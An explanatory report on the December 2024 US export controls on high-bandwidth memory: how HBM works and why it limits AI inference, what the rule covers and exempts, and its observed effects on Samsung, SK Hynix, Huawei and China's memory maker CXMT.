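# US export controls on high-bandwidth memory: the December 2024 rule and China's AI chips

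## High-bandwidth memory and the reasons for restricting it

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside the processor in almost every chip that trains or runs large AI models, and delivers data many times faster than the memory in an ordinary computer. On 2 December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, restricted exports of HBM to China through its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Earlier rules had barred China from buying the best American AI chips, and Chinese firms, especially Huawei, were designing their own. Those chips used HBM from South Korea, and BIS aimed to slow their production by cutting off the supply.

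The case for restricting high-bandwidth memory starts from the fact that AI processors can calculate far faster than memory can supply them with data.

### How manufacturers build HBM

HBM is made from DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the ordinary working memory of computers. In a normal server, DRAM chips sit on their own modules and connect to the processor through the circuit board, over relatively few wires. HBM makers instead pile up several DRAM dies (single pieces of silicon circuitry) and connect them with through-silicon vias, tiny vertical electrical links through the silicon. A base die at the bottom contains logic circuitry that handles traffic between the memory and the adjacent processor. The finished pile is called a stack.

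A packaging firm then mounts several stacks and the processor side by side on an interposer, usually a passive piece of silicon with dense copper wiring. According to the research group Epoch AI, this provides thousands of short, parallel data paths, far more than a circuit board can offer. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, joins two large processor dies to eight stacks. The whole package is called an AI accelerator, or loosely an "AI chip".

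Most of the speed comes from the number of wires. Each data pin on an HBM3 stack carries 6.4 gigabits per second, no more than a pin on a fast ordinary memory module. But the stack has 1,024 of them, and 1,024 × 6.4 ÷ 8 gives 819 gigabytes per second, where the ordinary module manages about 51. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, give the figures for each generation:

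| Generation | Introduced | Data pins | Bandwidth per stack (GB/s) | Maximum capacity per stack (GiB) | Nvidia processor that uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2013 | 1,024 | 128 | 4 | – |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 1,024 | 307 | 8 | V100 |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 1,024 | 461 | 24 | A100 |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 1,024 | 819 | 24 | H100 |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,024 | 1,254 | 48 | B100 |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 64 | R100 |

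### The memory wall

Memory bandwidth has still grown more slowly than processor speed. According to Ma and Patterson, the speed of Nvidia's chips at 64-bit arithmetic rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. Engineers call this problem the "memory wall", a term that William Wulf and Sally McKee coined in 1994, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026).

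Memory bandwidth limits language models most when they generate text. A model first processes the user's whole prompt at once, a phase called prefill. The chip uses each weight (a number the model learned in training) for many tokens, or word-pieces, at the same time, so arithmetic speed is usually the limit. The model then produces its answer one token at a time, a phase called decode. For every new token, the chip has to read the weights from memory again, and it uses each one only once. Patel and Singh (2026) explain in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* that the arithmetic units are idle for most of decode.

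A short formula gives the least time *t* that one token can take for a single user:

$$t = \frac{W + K}{B}$$

*W* is the size of the weights, *K* is the size of the key-value cache (the model's stored working on the text so far), and *B* is the memory bandwidth. If a model has 100 GB of weights and the conversation is short enough for the cache to be negligible, a chip with 3.2 terabytes per second of bandwidth reads the weights in 100 ÷ 3,200 of a second. It can therefore produce at most 32 tokens per second. At 1.6 terabytes per second the limit is 16, and a faster processor would not raise either limit.

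Huawei's Ascend 910C has 128 GB of HBM and 3.2 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, according to the technology site Tom's Hardware. The newer Ascend 950PR has the same capacity and half the bandwidth, and Epoch AI thinks its memory is probably not true HBM. The 910C can perform about 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 250 for every byte it reads from memory. Decode for one user needs only about one operation per byte, because each two-byte weight requires one multiplication and one addition, so more than 99% of the chip's arithmetic capacity goes unused.

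Long conversations lower the maximum speed because they enlarge the cache. Patel and Singh calculate that the cache of LLaMA-3 70B, a mid-sized open model, reaches about 43 GB at 128,000 tokens. In the example, adding a 40 GB cache lowers the two maximum speeds to about 23 and 11 tokens per second.

The formula gives a maximum speed, and real chips can fall well short of it. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed three small models on four Nvidia processors. With one of the models and a short text, the L4 reached 81% of the theoretical rate, while the H100, which has eleven times the bandwidth, reached 27%. Part of the H100's shortfall came from the delay as the host computer launched each small operation. Removing that delay made the H100 about 26% faster and the L4 only 3% faster. So for a single user, doubling the bandwidth of an already fast chip can bring much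 less than double the speed.

Data centres also serve several users at once where they can. If a chip handles fifty conversations together, one pass through the weights yields fifty tokens, and total output rises far above 32 tokens per second. This gain is limited because each conversation has its own cache, which the chip must read separately. Training is more like prefill than decode, so arithmetic often matters more than bandwidth. The memory wall affects all of these workloads, but a shortage of bandwidth slows decode the most.

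### Who makes HBM, and why a government can control it separately

Three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM): SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and Micron of the United States. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of the market, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to rounded figures in Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). Samsung may since have overtaken SK Hynix. Kwon's *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (2026) reports that the investment bank Bernstein estimates third-quarter HBM sales at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix. Bernstein inferred these figures from Korean export statistics.

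AI Frontiers estimates that three companies produce 97% of HBM wafers, so a government that can restrict all three controls almost the whole supply, whichever of them is largest. The International Energy Agency, cited by Patel and Singh, also identified a shortage of HBM that began in 2025 and expects it to last at least until the end of 2027.

HBM is also a separate product until late in the making of an AI chip. Memory companies fabricate and stack the dies in their own plants and sell finished stacks, while a different company, such as Taiwan's TSMC, fabricates the processor. Until the two are packaged together, a stack can be shipped across borders and declared at customs on its own. *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu 2025), a keynote to customers by Huawei's Eric Xu, describes plans for two products that use the same Ascend 950 processor die. Huawei packages the die with a cheaper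 memory for prefill and with a 4-terabyte-per-second memory for decode and training.

An export control on high-bandwidth memory would not stop memory built into the processor die, because it is not a separate part. The American firms Cerebras and Groq built AI chips that relied entirely on this on-die memory. Ma and Patterson write that language models soon became too large for it, and both firms had to add external DRAM.

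### The rules of 2022 and 2023

In October 2022 BIS restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips, computers that contain them, and some of the equipment used to make advanced chips. The chip controls also applied to foreign-made products whose makers relied on US technology. In October 2023 BIS adjusted the performance limits for chips, extended the licence requirement to more countries and added further chipmaking equipment. Neither round imposed a country-wide restriction on HBM. The Washington think tank CSIS points out in *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* that a Chinese company could not buy an Nvidia H100 but could buy large volumes of the memory for a rival chip.

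### BIS's argument

The December 2024 rule extended export controls to loose stacks of high-bandwidth memory above a set bandwidth per square millimetre. The reasoning behind it has four premises and a conclusion.

1. **Advanced AI chips need HBM.** BIS writes that almost all advanced chips bound for AI data centres contain it. As processors get faster, memory capacity and bandwidth have to grow with them, or the processor cannot reach its full capability. BIS considers HBM critical to both training and inference (the running of a trained model) at scale.

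2. **Chinese AI chips rely on imported HBM.** BIS states this of China's domestically designed chips in general. CSIS, writing in the same month, named Samsung as Huawei's most notable supplier.

3. **The foreign makers are within reach of US law.** Micron is an American company. For the two Korean makers BIS uses a foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to goods that companies make abroad with US technology, software or tools. Samsung and SK Hynix make all their chips with US equipment, CSIS notes, and that brings their HBM under the rule.

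4. **A domestic replacement will be slow.** The aim of slowing Chinese chip production by this route assumes as much. Wang, in *Export Controls and HBM*, an analysis from December 2024, put Chinese memory makers roughly six to eight years behind. Samsung had begun mass production of HBM2 in 2016 and SK Hynix in 2018, while ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker, had only just started. The same US package also restricted equipment for making HBM, including advanced tools for through-silicon vias, which would make catching up harder.

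5. **Therefore, restricting HBM slows China's production of AI chips.** BIS describes the stacks as an important part of the production process for such chips, and gives the purpose of the control as to "slow PRC attempts to indigenize advanced AI chip production".

BIS also justifies the HBM control by what AI chips could do for the Chinese state. In the preamble passage introducing the control, it says that advanced AI and supercomputing can enable military and intelligence applications, support powerful offensive cyber operations, and make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction. It adds that they can assist mass surveillance, and through it human rights abuses.

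Elsewhere in the preamble, BIS says that large AI models can condense a great deal of information into points a commander could act on, which it thinks could change the nature of warfare. It says more computing power could also improve the calculations used to design and test weapons, and support autonomous weapons. It adds that facial and voice recognition could help the authorities track minorities and political dissidents. BIS ties these risks to China's policy of Military-Civil Fusion, which seeks to remove the barriers between civilian research and the defence industry, and to the Communist Party's goal of a world-class military by 2049.

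These concerns are also the legal basis for restricting HBM. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 makes it US policy to restrict exports that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential and harm US national security. The Act also covers restrictions that further US foreign policy, including the protection of human rights. BIS cites both grounds for its HBM controls.

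## What the rule controls, and where it stops

The rule added HBM to the Commerce Control List, the US government's list of goods subject to export restrictions. The new entry is ECCN 3A090.c, alongside 3A090.a and 3A090.b, which cover advanced AI chips. The rule took effect on 2 December 2024, but the Bureau of Industry and Security gave exporters until 31 December to comply with the HBM provisions, so those provisions did not affect purchases that Chinese firms completed before then.

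### Memory bandwidth density

A single measurement decides whether the entry covers a piece of memory:

$$\text{memory bandwidth density} = \frac{\text{bandwidth (GB/s)}}{\text{area (mm}^2\text{)}}$$

HBM needs a licence if its bandwidth divided by its area is greater than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. The area is the footprint of the stack, or of the package if the stack sits inside one. The table uses Ma and Patterson's bandwidths for HBM, typical figures for the fastest graphics and phone memory, and approximate areas.

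| Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Area (mm²) | Density (GB/s per mm²) | Above the limit of 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 stack | 307 | 92 | 3.3 | Yes |
| HBM2E stack | 461 | 110 | 4.2 | Yes |
| HBM3 stack | 819 | 121 | 6.8 | Yes |
| HBM3E stack | 1,254 | 121 | 10.4 | Yes |
| GDDR7 graphics memory | 128 | 168 | 0.8 | No |
| LPDDR5X phone memory | 68 | 174 | 0.4 | No |

The limit falls in a wide gap between HBM and other memory. BIS wrote in December 2024 that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit and that ordinary consumer DRAM would fall below it.

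A limit on bandwidth alone would have been easier to design around. If BIS had set the limit at 500 GB/s per stack, a memory company could have halved the HBM3 stack, to about 410 GB/s on 60 mm², and a chip designer could have used eight halves in place of four full stacks. BIS limited bandwidth density instead because it expected switching to smaller units to cost little. The half-size stack still has a density of 6.8 GB/s per mm², so the control covers it. To get under the limit, a manufacturer would have to spread the full 819 GB/s over at least 410 mm², more than three times the present area, and space beside a processor is scarce.

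Names such as HBM2 and HBM3 come from JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, and do not determine what is controlled. The entry covers any DRAM above the limit, including custom designs that do not conform to a JEDEC standard.

BIS has since edited the wider 3A090 entry, but the HBM limit appears to stand. BIS's newest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply AI chips to data centres anywhere that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), notes that this requirement does not cover 3A090.c, the HBM provision. The firm's list of the rule's main changes includes none to the HBM limit.

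### Who needs a licence

An exporter needs a licence to send controlled HBM to China, Macau or any other member of Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. Hong Kong counts as part of China. The requirement also covers shipments from one foreign country to another and transfers between companies inside China.

BIS presumes that it will approve a license application if neither the recipient nor its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. An American or Korean company's factory in China would qualify. BIS presumes that it will refuse all other applications.

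A Chinese company cannot avoid the licence requirement by taking delivery outside China. For example, an exporter needs a licence to ship HBM to Singapore if it knows, or has reason to know, that the HBM is for the subsidiary of a Chinese chip designer. BIS reviews these applications under its policy for advanced AI chips. That policy is still a presumption of denial in most circumstances, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026).

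The HBM control covers fewer countries than the one on AI chips. The 2023 chip rules also required licences for exports to two groups of countries, D:1 and D:4. HBM can go to countries in those groups without a licence if they are not also in D:5 and no restriction on the buyer or the use applies. But BIS barred HBM from two licence exceptions that ease exports of some advanced chips, because it feared that buyers would divert loose stacks into AI processors.

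For Korean-made HBM, the control depends on the advanced computing foreign direct product rule, which BIS introduced in October 2022. It covers a listed product from a foreign factory in either of two cases:

- the product directly results from specified US technology or software; or
- the factory, or a major component of it, is itself the result of US technology or software.

A production machine can be a major component, so a stack shipped from Korea to Shenzhen needs a US licence even if it never enters the United States. The November 2026 rule kept this provision's worldwide scope, according to Morrison Foerster.

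### License Exception HBM

BIS's License Exception HBM lets companies ship some older memory without applying for a licence, provided the stack's bandwidth density is below 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre. Based on the approximate areas in the table, only slower HBM2 qualifies. The original 256 GB/s version has a density of 2.8, while a 307 GB/s stack is just over the limit at 3.34.

The exception serves companies that send memory to China for packaging. The exporter must have its headquarters in the United States or in Country Group A:5, a list of US partners that includes South Korea, and must not have a Chinese parent. The other conditions trace the memory through each step:

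1. The designer of the finished chip buys the memory directly. Sales through distributors do not qualify.
2. The exporter ships it straight to the packaging site. The only permitted intermediaries are freight and customs agents working for that site.
3. The site is not a Chinese facility that also produces advanced-node chips, BIS's term for chips made with the most advanced processes.
4. If an American or allied company runs the site, it confirms in writing that it packaged the memory and sent it to the named designer. Any other site returns the finished chips to the exporter, who counts the HBM units in them.
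5. The finished chip stays within the performance limits for AI chips. BIS allowed allied packaging sites to exceed them only where a separate temporary licence permitted the work.

The count has a tolerance of 1%. Suppose a Korean company ships 10,000 stacks to a Chinese packaging firm and the returned chips contain 9,850. The 1.5% shortfall is what BIS calls a red flag, and the exporter must resolve it before passing the chips to the designer or sending more HBM to either company. If it cannot, it must notify BIS within 60 days of discovering the discrepancy, giving the dates, quantities and companies involved and what it has done about the problem. BIS expected about ten notifications a year.

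Some Chinese chip designers could in principle meet these conditions and obtain slow HBM2 for chips too weak to count as advanced AI chips. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls* describes the eligible buyer as a designer "not otherwise prohibited from receipt of the items". That rules out Huawei, which is on the Entity List (BIS's list of organisations to which exports of controlled goods need a licence).

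### The temporary general licence

For newer memory, BIS gave companies time to adjust by adding HBM to an existing temporary general licence, which they could use without applying. The licence let them send advanced computing parts to China for manufacturing if the final users were outside China and the other restricted countries and were not companies headquartered in China.

BIS relaxed the condition on final users for HBM. Once a manufacturer had built the memory into another product, that product could go to any destination unless it was an advanced computing item listed in the licence. BIS explained that some consumer electronics contain HBM without posing a concern for advanced AI. It set the HBM permission to run until 31 December 2026.

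The permission seems to have disappeared from the regulations a year early. It was in paragraph (d) of a supplement to Part 736 of the export regulations, and BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) had amended that supplement only until 1 January 2026. The December 2024 rule changed the end date written in the paragraph but apparently did not change when the paragraph itself expired. BIS's copy of *Supplement No. 1 to Part 736*, updated in February 2025, still had the earlier expiry date in a note at the top.

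*Recent Changes* (2026), from the government's online code, the eCFR, recorded the expiry on that day. By May 2026, paragraph (d) read only "Reserved", according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 736*, a commercial copy of the regulations. The November 2026 rule does not amend Part 736, so it did not restore the permission. BIS may still honour the later date, but the text a company would be relying on is no longer in the regulations.

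### Memory inside a finished chip

The HBM entry stops applying once a manufacturer packages the memory with a processor, because it excludes any package that contains both HBM and logic and whose main function is processing. BIS specifies that the entry does cover HBM permanently attached to a logic chip that serves as its control interface, so having a base die does not exempt a loose stack from the control.

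A finished AI chip that is powerful enough falls under 3A090.a or 3A090.b instead. Those entries use total processing performance, a score that multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, and performance density, which relates that score to chip area. BIS made the exclusion because it considers the controls on the finished product sufficient. It was concerned about the stand-alone stack, which a Chinese company could package with its own processor.

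As a result, a foreign chip below the processing limits needs no licence for its HBM, however much it contains, although the same stacks would need one if shipped separately.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) moved some sales to China of chips above those limits from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. According to Covington, the chips must have total processing performance below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Five HBM3E stacks at 1,254 GB/s each provide 6,270 GB/s, so a chip could carry five and still qualify. BIS will therefore consider an application to sell a Chinese company an American processor containing five HBM3E stacks, but it presumes denial if the application is to sell that company even one stack separately.

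### Equipment for making HBM

The December rule's controls on equipment for making HBM cover two steps in producing through-silicon vias. The manufacturer first etches deep, narrow holes into the silicon and fills them with metal. It later grinds the wafer thin and etches the back until the ends of the vias appear, a step called the reveal etch.

For the first step, the rule controls machines designed to etch holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, at more than 7 micrometres per minute and with less than 2% variation. Such a machine would etch a via 5 micrometres wide and 50 deep in about seven minutes. BIS believes that the ten-to-one ratio separates advanced packaging from older processes, and that manufacturers need the speed and uniformity for high-volume production. For the reveal etch, the rule controls machines that can stop at a precise depth and compensate for uneven grinding.

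### The definition of advanced DRAM

BIS also changed which memory factories count as advanced. Factories in China that make "advanced-node" chips face much broader restrictions, because suppliers need a licence for any item subject to US export law if they know the factory will use it to make those chips. Previously, DRAM counted as advanced-node if its half-pitch, a measure of how closely the circuit lines lie together, was 18 nanometres or less. BIS found that manufacturers could fit in much more memory while keeping the half-pitch above 18 nanometres, by using more compact cells or stacking dies. The old test also did not cover HBM.

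The December rule replaced the half-pitch test with two alternatives, a memory cell smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or a density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. Density is the combined capacity of all the dies in a stack divided by the stack's footprint. A 24 GB HBM3 stack holds 192 gigabits on about 121 mm², or 1.6 gigabits per square millimetre, more than five times the limit. BIS said it wanted to prevent future workarounds, especially for HBM production, without changing the current reach of its factory controls.

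BIS revised those figures about six weeks later, on 16 January 2025, in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which amended the December rule and extended the public comment period to 14 March. The amendment broadened the definition by raising the cell-area limit to 0.0026 square micrometres, lowering the density limit to 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, and adding any DRAM die with more than 3,000 through-silicon vias. The via count applies directly to HBM dies, even if a factory makes them with an older process. Companies had until 31 January 2025 to comply.

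### The exemptions for Japan and the Netherlands

Much chipmaking equipment comes from outside the United States, so BIS wrote two further foreign direct product rules for it. One covers specified machines, including via etchers, bound for Macau or any D:5 country. The other covers a wider range of machines for companies marked "Footnote 5" on the Entity List for their role in advanced chipmaking. BIS left CXMT off the Entity List, so the Footnote 5 rule does not apply to its purchases.

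Both rules can apply to a foreign machine because of a single chip inside it. Based on its study of supply chains, BIS presumes that chip factories have used at least one qualifying US tool to make any integrated circuit. A machine on the relevant list that contains a chip therefore raises a red flag, which the seller must resolve before shipping.

Japan and the Netherlands, home to several of the largest equipment makers, are on a list of countries that BIS largely exempted. Under the country-wide rule, a company can ship the specified machines from a listed country without a US licence unless it or its parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The Footnote 5 rule generally does not apply to listed countries either. BIS exempted these countries because their governments belong to international export-control arrangements and have their own legal authority to restrict the key machines.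 Japanese law therefore mainly determines whether a Japanese via etcher can be shipped from Japan to a Chinese memory factory.

South Korea is not on the list. Even if it were, its HBM would still be controlled, because the exemption covers chipmaking equipment, not memory.

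## What was observed at Samsung, SK Hynix, Huawei and CXMT

### Samsung and the stockpile

Samsung sold China large amounts of HBM in the last weeks before exporters had to comply with the rule. The main figures are analysts' estimates, not company data. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) estimates that Samsung supplied 11.4 million stacks directly to China, 7 million of them in the month between the rule's announcement and the compliance deadline. Other suppliers and indirect shipments bring the estimated total to 13 million.

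Patel and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis attribute the rush to Samsung's failure to get its HBM into Western AI chips, which left it with memory to sell, and to months of signals from US officials and the press that the restrictions were coming. The Chinese customers then passed the stacks on to Huawei.

Epoch AI also uses the figure of 13 million stacks, but it appears to come from SemiAnalysis's count, so it isn't independent confirmation. Epoch AI treats the whole amount as a stockpile from late 2024, though SemiAnalysis's total may include some stacks that arrived after the deadline.

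Huawei's Ascend 910C has 128 GB of memory, or eight stacks of 16 GB, so 13 million stacks would be enough for about 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI estimates how much of the stockpile Huawei still had at the start of 2026:

1. It assumes that Huawei received 80% of the stacks, or 10.4 million.
2. In late 2024 and 2025 Huawei used the memory in roughly 300,000 Ascend 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs. The finished chips contained about 6.1 million stacks.
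3. Epoch AI assumes that 20% of chips failed in packaging, which raises the number of stacks used to 7.6 million.
4. That leaves 2.8 million stacks, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs after the same packaging losses.

The result depends heavily on the packaging yield (the share of packaged chips that work), which Huawei does not publish. The same calculation leaves enough memory for about 410,000 chips if the yield is 90% instead of 80%, but only about 150,000 if it is 70%. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of that year. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile during 2026.

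In its results for the first quarter of 2025, Samsung blamed lower HBM sales on export controls on AI chips and on customers waiting for an improved HBM3E. It did not separate the effects of the two, so its statement does not show how much of the fall the December rule caused. A comparison with the previous quarter would also exaggerate the loss, because that quarter included the December rush.

### SK Hynix and the worldwide shortage

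SK Hynix had less Chinese business to lose. If SemiAnalysis's count is right, all suppliers and routes other than Samsung's direct sales account for only 1.6 million stacks. SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since the United States tightened restrictions on Huawei in 2020. Investigators have found SK Hynix memory inside a Huawei chip, but SK Hynix's statement could still be true, because a buyer can resell memory without the manufacturer's knowledge.

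For both Korean companies, demand elsewhere soon outweighed the lost sales. At $15 per gigabyte, a price Epoch AI uses in its estimates, the 11.4 million stacks Samsung sent to China would have been worth about $2.7 billion. In *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) put 2025 revenue from all DRAM at $72.3 billion for Samsung and $52.1 billion for SK Hynix. Bernstein estimates Samsung's HBM sales in the third quarter of 2026 alone at $8.7 billion, about three times the value of the stacks sent to China.

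The shortage extended to ordinary DRAM, which had become more profitable than HBM by early 2026. Wang and colleagues report first-quarter operating margins of 81% at Samsung and 73% at SK Hynix. They expect DRAM supply to fall short of demand by a high single-digit percentage in 2026, and by more in 2027. They add that with so many other buyers, the Korean companies have even less reason to risk breaking the export rules for Chinese customers.

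### Huawei's choice of memory

The firmest evidence about Huawei's supply comes from a teardown by TechInsights, a Canadian company that specialises in taking chips apart to identify their components. The company found Korean HBM2E in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading AI chip of 2025. According to Epoch AI, the memory came from Samsung and SK Hynix, and TSMC made the processor dies.

The chip's specifications fit that finding. Its bandwidth of 3.2 TB/s across eight stacks works out to 400 GB/s per stack, which is above the maximum for HBM2 (307 GB/s) but within the limit for HBM2E (461 GB/s). But a teardown cannot show when Huawei obtained the memory or how much more it has.

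The two chips in Huawei's next generation, the Ascend 950 series, differ in their memory:

| Chip | Memory capacity | Bandwidth | Probable memory | Evidence for the memory type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | Samsung and SK Hynix HBM2E | Teardown |
| Ascend 950PR | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | LPDDR or something close to it | Epoch AI's inference |
| Ascend 950DT | 144 GB, or 96 GB in a smaller version | 4 TB/s | HBM3 or better | Epoch AI's inference from Huawei's specifications |

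Huawei describes the 950PR's memory as its own custom design. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the slower and cheaper memory common in phones. In a picture said to show the chip, the memory modules sit too far from the processor dies to be HBM. The timing also fits, because Huawei was mass-producing the 950PR in the first quarter of 2026, when the Chinese memory maker CXMT was producing plenty of LPDDR but very little HBM. Epoch AI does not rule out that CXMT designed a hybrid memory specially for Huawei. A teardown of the chip could settle the question.

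The 950DT needs much faster memory. Its advertised bandwidth is 4 TB/s, and according to Epoch AI it has room for four stacks, so each would have to supply about 1,000 GB/s. Standard HBM3 reaches only 819 GB/s per stack, or about 3.3 TB/s for four. Huawei therefore needs HBM3E or a custom design faster than standard HBM3.

The 950DT depends on new memory supplies because Huawei cannot use its old stockpile for this chip. Epoch AI says most of the stockpiled memory is HBM2E in 16 GB stacks, while even the smaller 950DT needs four 24 GB stacks. The remaining Korean memory is useful mainly for making more 910Cs. Huawei scheduled the 950DT for the fourth quarter of 2026, about three quarters after the 950PR entered mass production.

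These choices suggest that Huawei is rationing HBM. It puts the slower memory in a chip for prefill and keeps the faster memory for decode, where bandwidth matters most. Epoch AI finds no sign in Huawei's plans up to 2029 that the company intends to keep using slower memory, so the 950PR looks like a response to a temporary shortage.

A prefill chip with slower memory can make sense even without an HBM shortage. Epoch AI points out that Nvidia, the largest buyer of HBM, sells a processor with similar arithmetic performance and graphics memory that also runs at 1.6 terabytes per second. American AI companies may be using it for prefill too. The stronger sign of scarcity is therefore that Huawei released the chip that needed no HBM before the other one.

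Prices are harder to interpret because memory has become expensive everywhere. Huawei and three other Chinese designers raised the prices of their AI chips by 20% to 50% in September 2026 as memory costs rose, according to Reuters reporting relayed in *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026). No export control limits Nvidia's memory purchases, yet even Nvidia is reducing the memory planned for its 2027 flagship, according to Epoch AI. Some of the Chinese price increase would probably have happened without the rule.

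China's requests in trade talks are more direct evidence of the rule's effect. According to Patel and colleagues, Chinese officials asked the United States in 2025 to relax its restrictions on HBM, but did not ask for more access to TSMC or to lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. If that account is accurate, the Chinese government considered memory the more urgent problem. Some HBM still reaches China illegally, and Reuters' anonymous sources say it can cost several times the usual price.

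### CXMT's progress towards HBM3E

CXMT had just begun mass production of HBM2 when BIS announced the rule. By late 2026 it was making small quantities of HBM3E, two generations after HBM2E, and it seems to have largely skipped HBM3. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues wrote that CXMT was still struggling to produce a stable supply of HBM3 with eight dies per stack, and was having more trouble with twelve. They thought CXMT was increasingly likely to focus on HBM3E because customers wanted more competitive memory for 2027.

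Three reports describe the start of HBM3E production differently:

- In August 2026, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities.
- Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* used the term "risk production", which means manufacturing before a process has passed all its tests, and gave 2027 as a possible date for mass production.
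- On 28 October, Reuters reported that CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months. Its information came from two anonymous people familiar with the matter, as Popa relates.

The August report says CXMT had already started producing HBM3E, while the October report says it was about to start. They are probably describing different stages. CXMT must have made some HBM3E by October, because the October report says it had already sent samples to several Chinese AI chip designers. The most likely sequence is trial production by August, limited production for customers around the end of 2026 (the two months in the Reuters report end in late December), and mass production in 2027 at the earliest.

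The same sources told Reuters that CXMT's yield is 20% to 30%, against about 70% at SK Hynix. At a 25% yield, CXMT would have to start 400 HBM units to get 100 working ones, nearly three times the roughly 143 that SK Hynix would need.

Wang and colleagues at SemiAnalysis had used a similar number four months earlier. They assumed that 35% of CXMT's memory dies would pass their first tests and that 70% of the stacks made from them would work, which gives an overall yield of about 25%. This only weakly supports the October figure, because it is a model input rather than a measurement and it describes eight-die HBM3. They expected a lower yield for twelve-die HBM3E.

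CXMT's HBM3E may also be slower than its name implies. One of Reuters' sources said that in tests it performed closer to SK Hynix's HBM3 than to its HBM3E. If that comparison refers to bandwidth, CXMT's stacks run below about 1,040 GB/s, the midpoint between the two standards. The 950DT needs about 1,000 GB/s from each stack, so CXMT's memory might barely meet that requirement or fall slightly short. According to Popa, CXMT has sent customers a standard design and a revised one meant to improve yields, and the product will probably cost more than its foreign equivalents.

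CXMT calls its product HBM3E, a generation that came out in 2023, so by name the company is about three years behind. The product's reported performance is at the level of HBM3, which came out in 2022, so by performance CXMT is about four years behind. The December 2024 analysis put Chinese memory makers six to eight years behind, but it compared dates of mass production, which CXMT has not yet reached with HBM3E.

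### Equipment and the small share of HBM

According to the analysts Patel and colleagues, CXMT expected to be added to the Entity List, so it bought several years' worth of tools in 2024. They do not say how many of those tools were for HBM. As of September 2025, CXMT had not installed what it needed to convert its ordinary DRAM lines.

CXMT could also keep buying some important machines. Patel and colleagues say Japanese companies could still supply advanced equipment for making through-silicon vias. Epoch AI lists via etchers from the American company Lam Research as controlled and those from Japan's Tokyo Electron as uncontrolled. The United States restricts some advanced bonding machines for HBM3, but SemiAnalysis thinks CXMT can run older ones more slowly without adding much to its costs.

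Access to equipment may explain only part of CXMT's low yield. Wang and colleagues regard stacking as the main obstacle, because thin dies can crack or warp and a single bad bond can ruin a stack. Experience helps with these problems, but CXMT has made few tall stacks. Even the leading companies lose some twelve-die HBM4 stacks to cracking and heat.

CXMT also has a commercial reason not to make much HBM. A wafer of ordinary DRAM yields more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM and, at 2026 prices, earns a higher margin. Wang and colleagues estimate that at the end of 2025 CXMT used about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month, or 2%, for HBM. According to CXMT's filings, about 99% of its 2025 revenue came from ordinary and low-power DRAM, and the prospectus for its stock-market listing does not mention HBM among the projects the company plans to fund.

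CXMT's low HBM output so far is therefore an unreliable measure of the export controls' effect. The controls and CXMT's inexperience both contributed, but high DRAM prices would have discouraged any company in its position from moving wafers to HBM. Wang and colleagues expect government pressure to push CXMT towards HBM anyway, because China wants to make its own AI chips.

### CXMT's legal status

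BIS's reason for leaving CXMT off the Entity List in December 2024 is unclear. Patel and colleagues call the omission a failure of the Biden administration but do not explain it. An oversight seems unlikely, since the December rules also restricted equipment for making HBM, and CXMT was the leading Chinese company trying to make HBM.

The Trump administration has not added CXMT to the Entity List either. Shepardson (2026), in *Trump's Commerce chief Lutnick criticized over chip exports after Nvidia CEO resignation*, cites a June Reuters report that the administration had held off on listing CXMT, the AI company DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms that officials had flagged as security risks. As of 12 November 2026, the government had announced no additions to the list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. That day Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate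 Intelligence Committee, urged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to bar CXMT from the US market and cut off its access to American technology.

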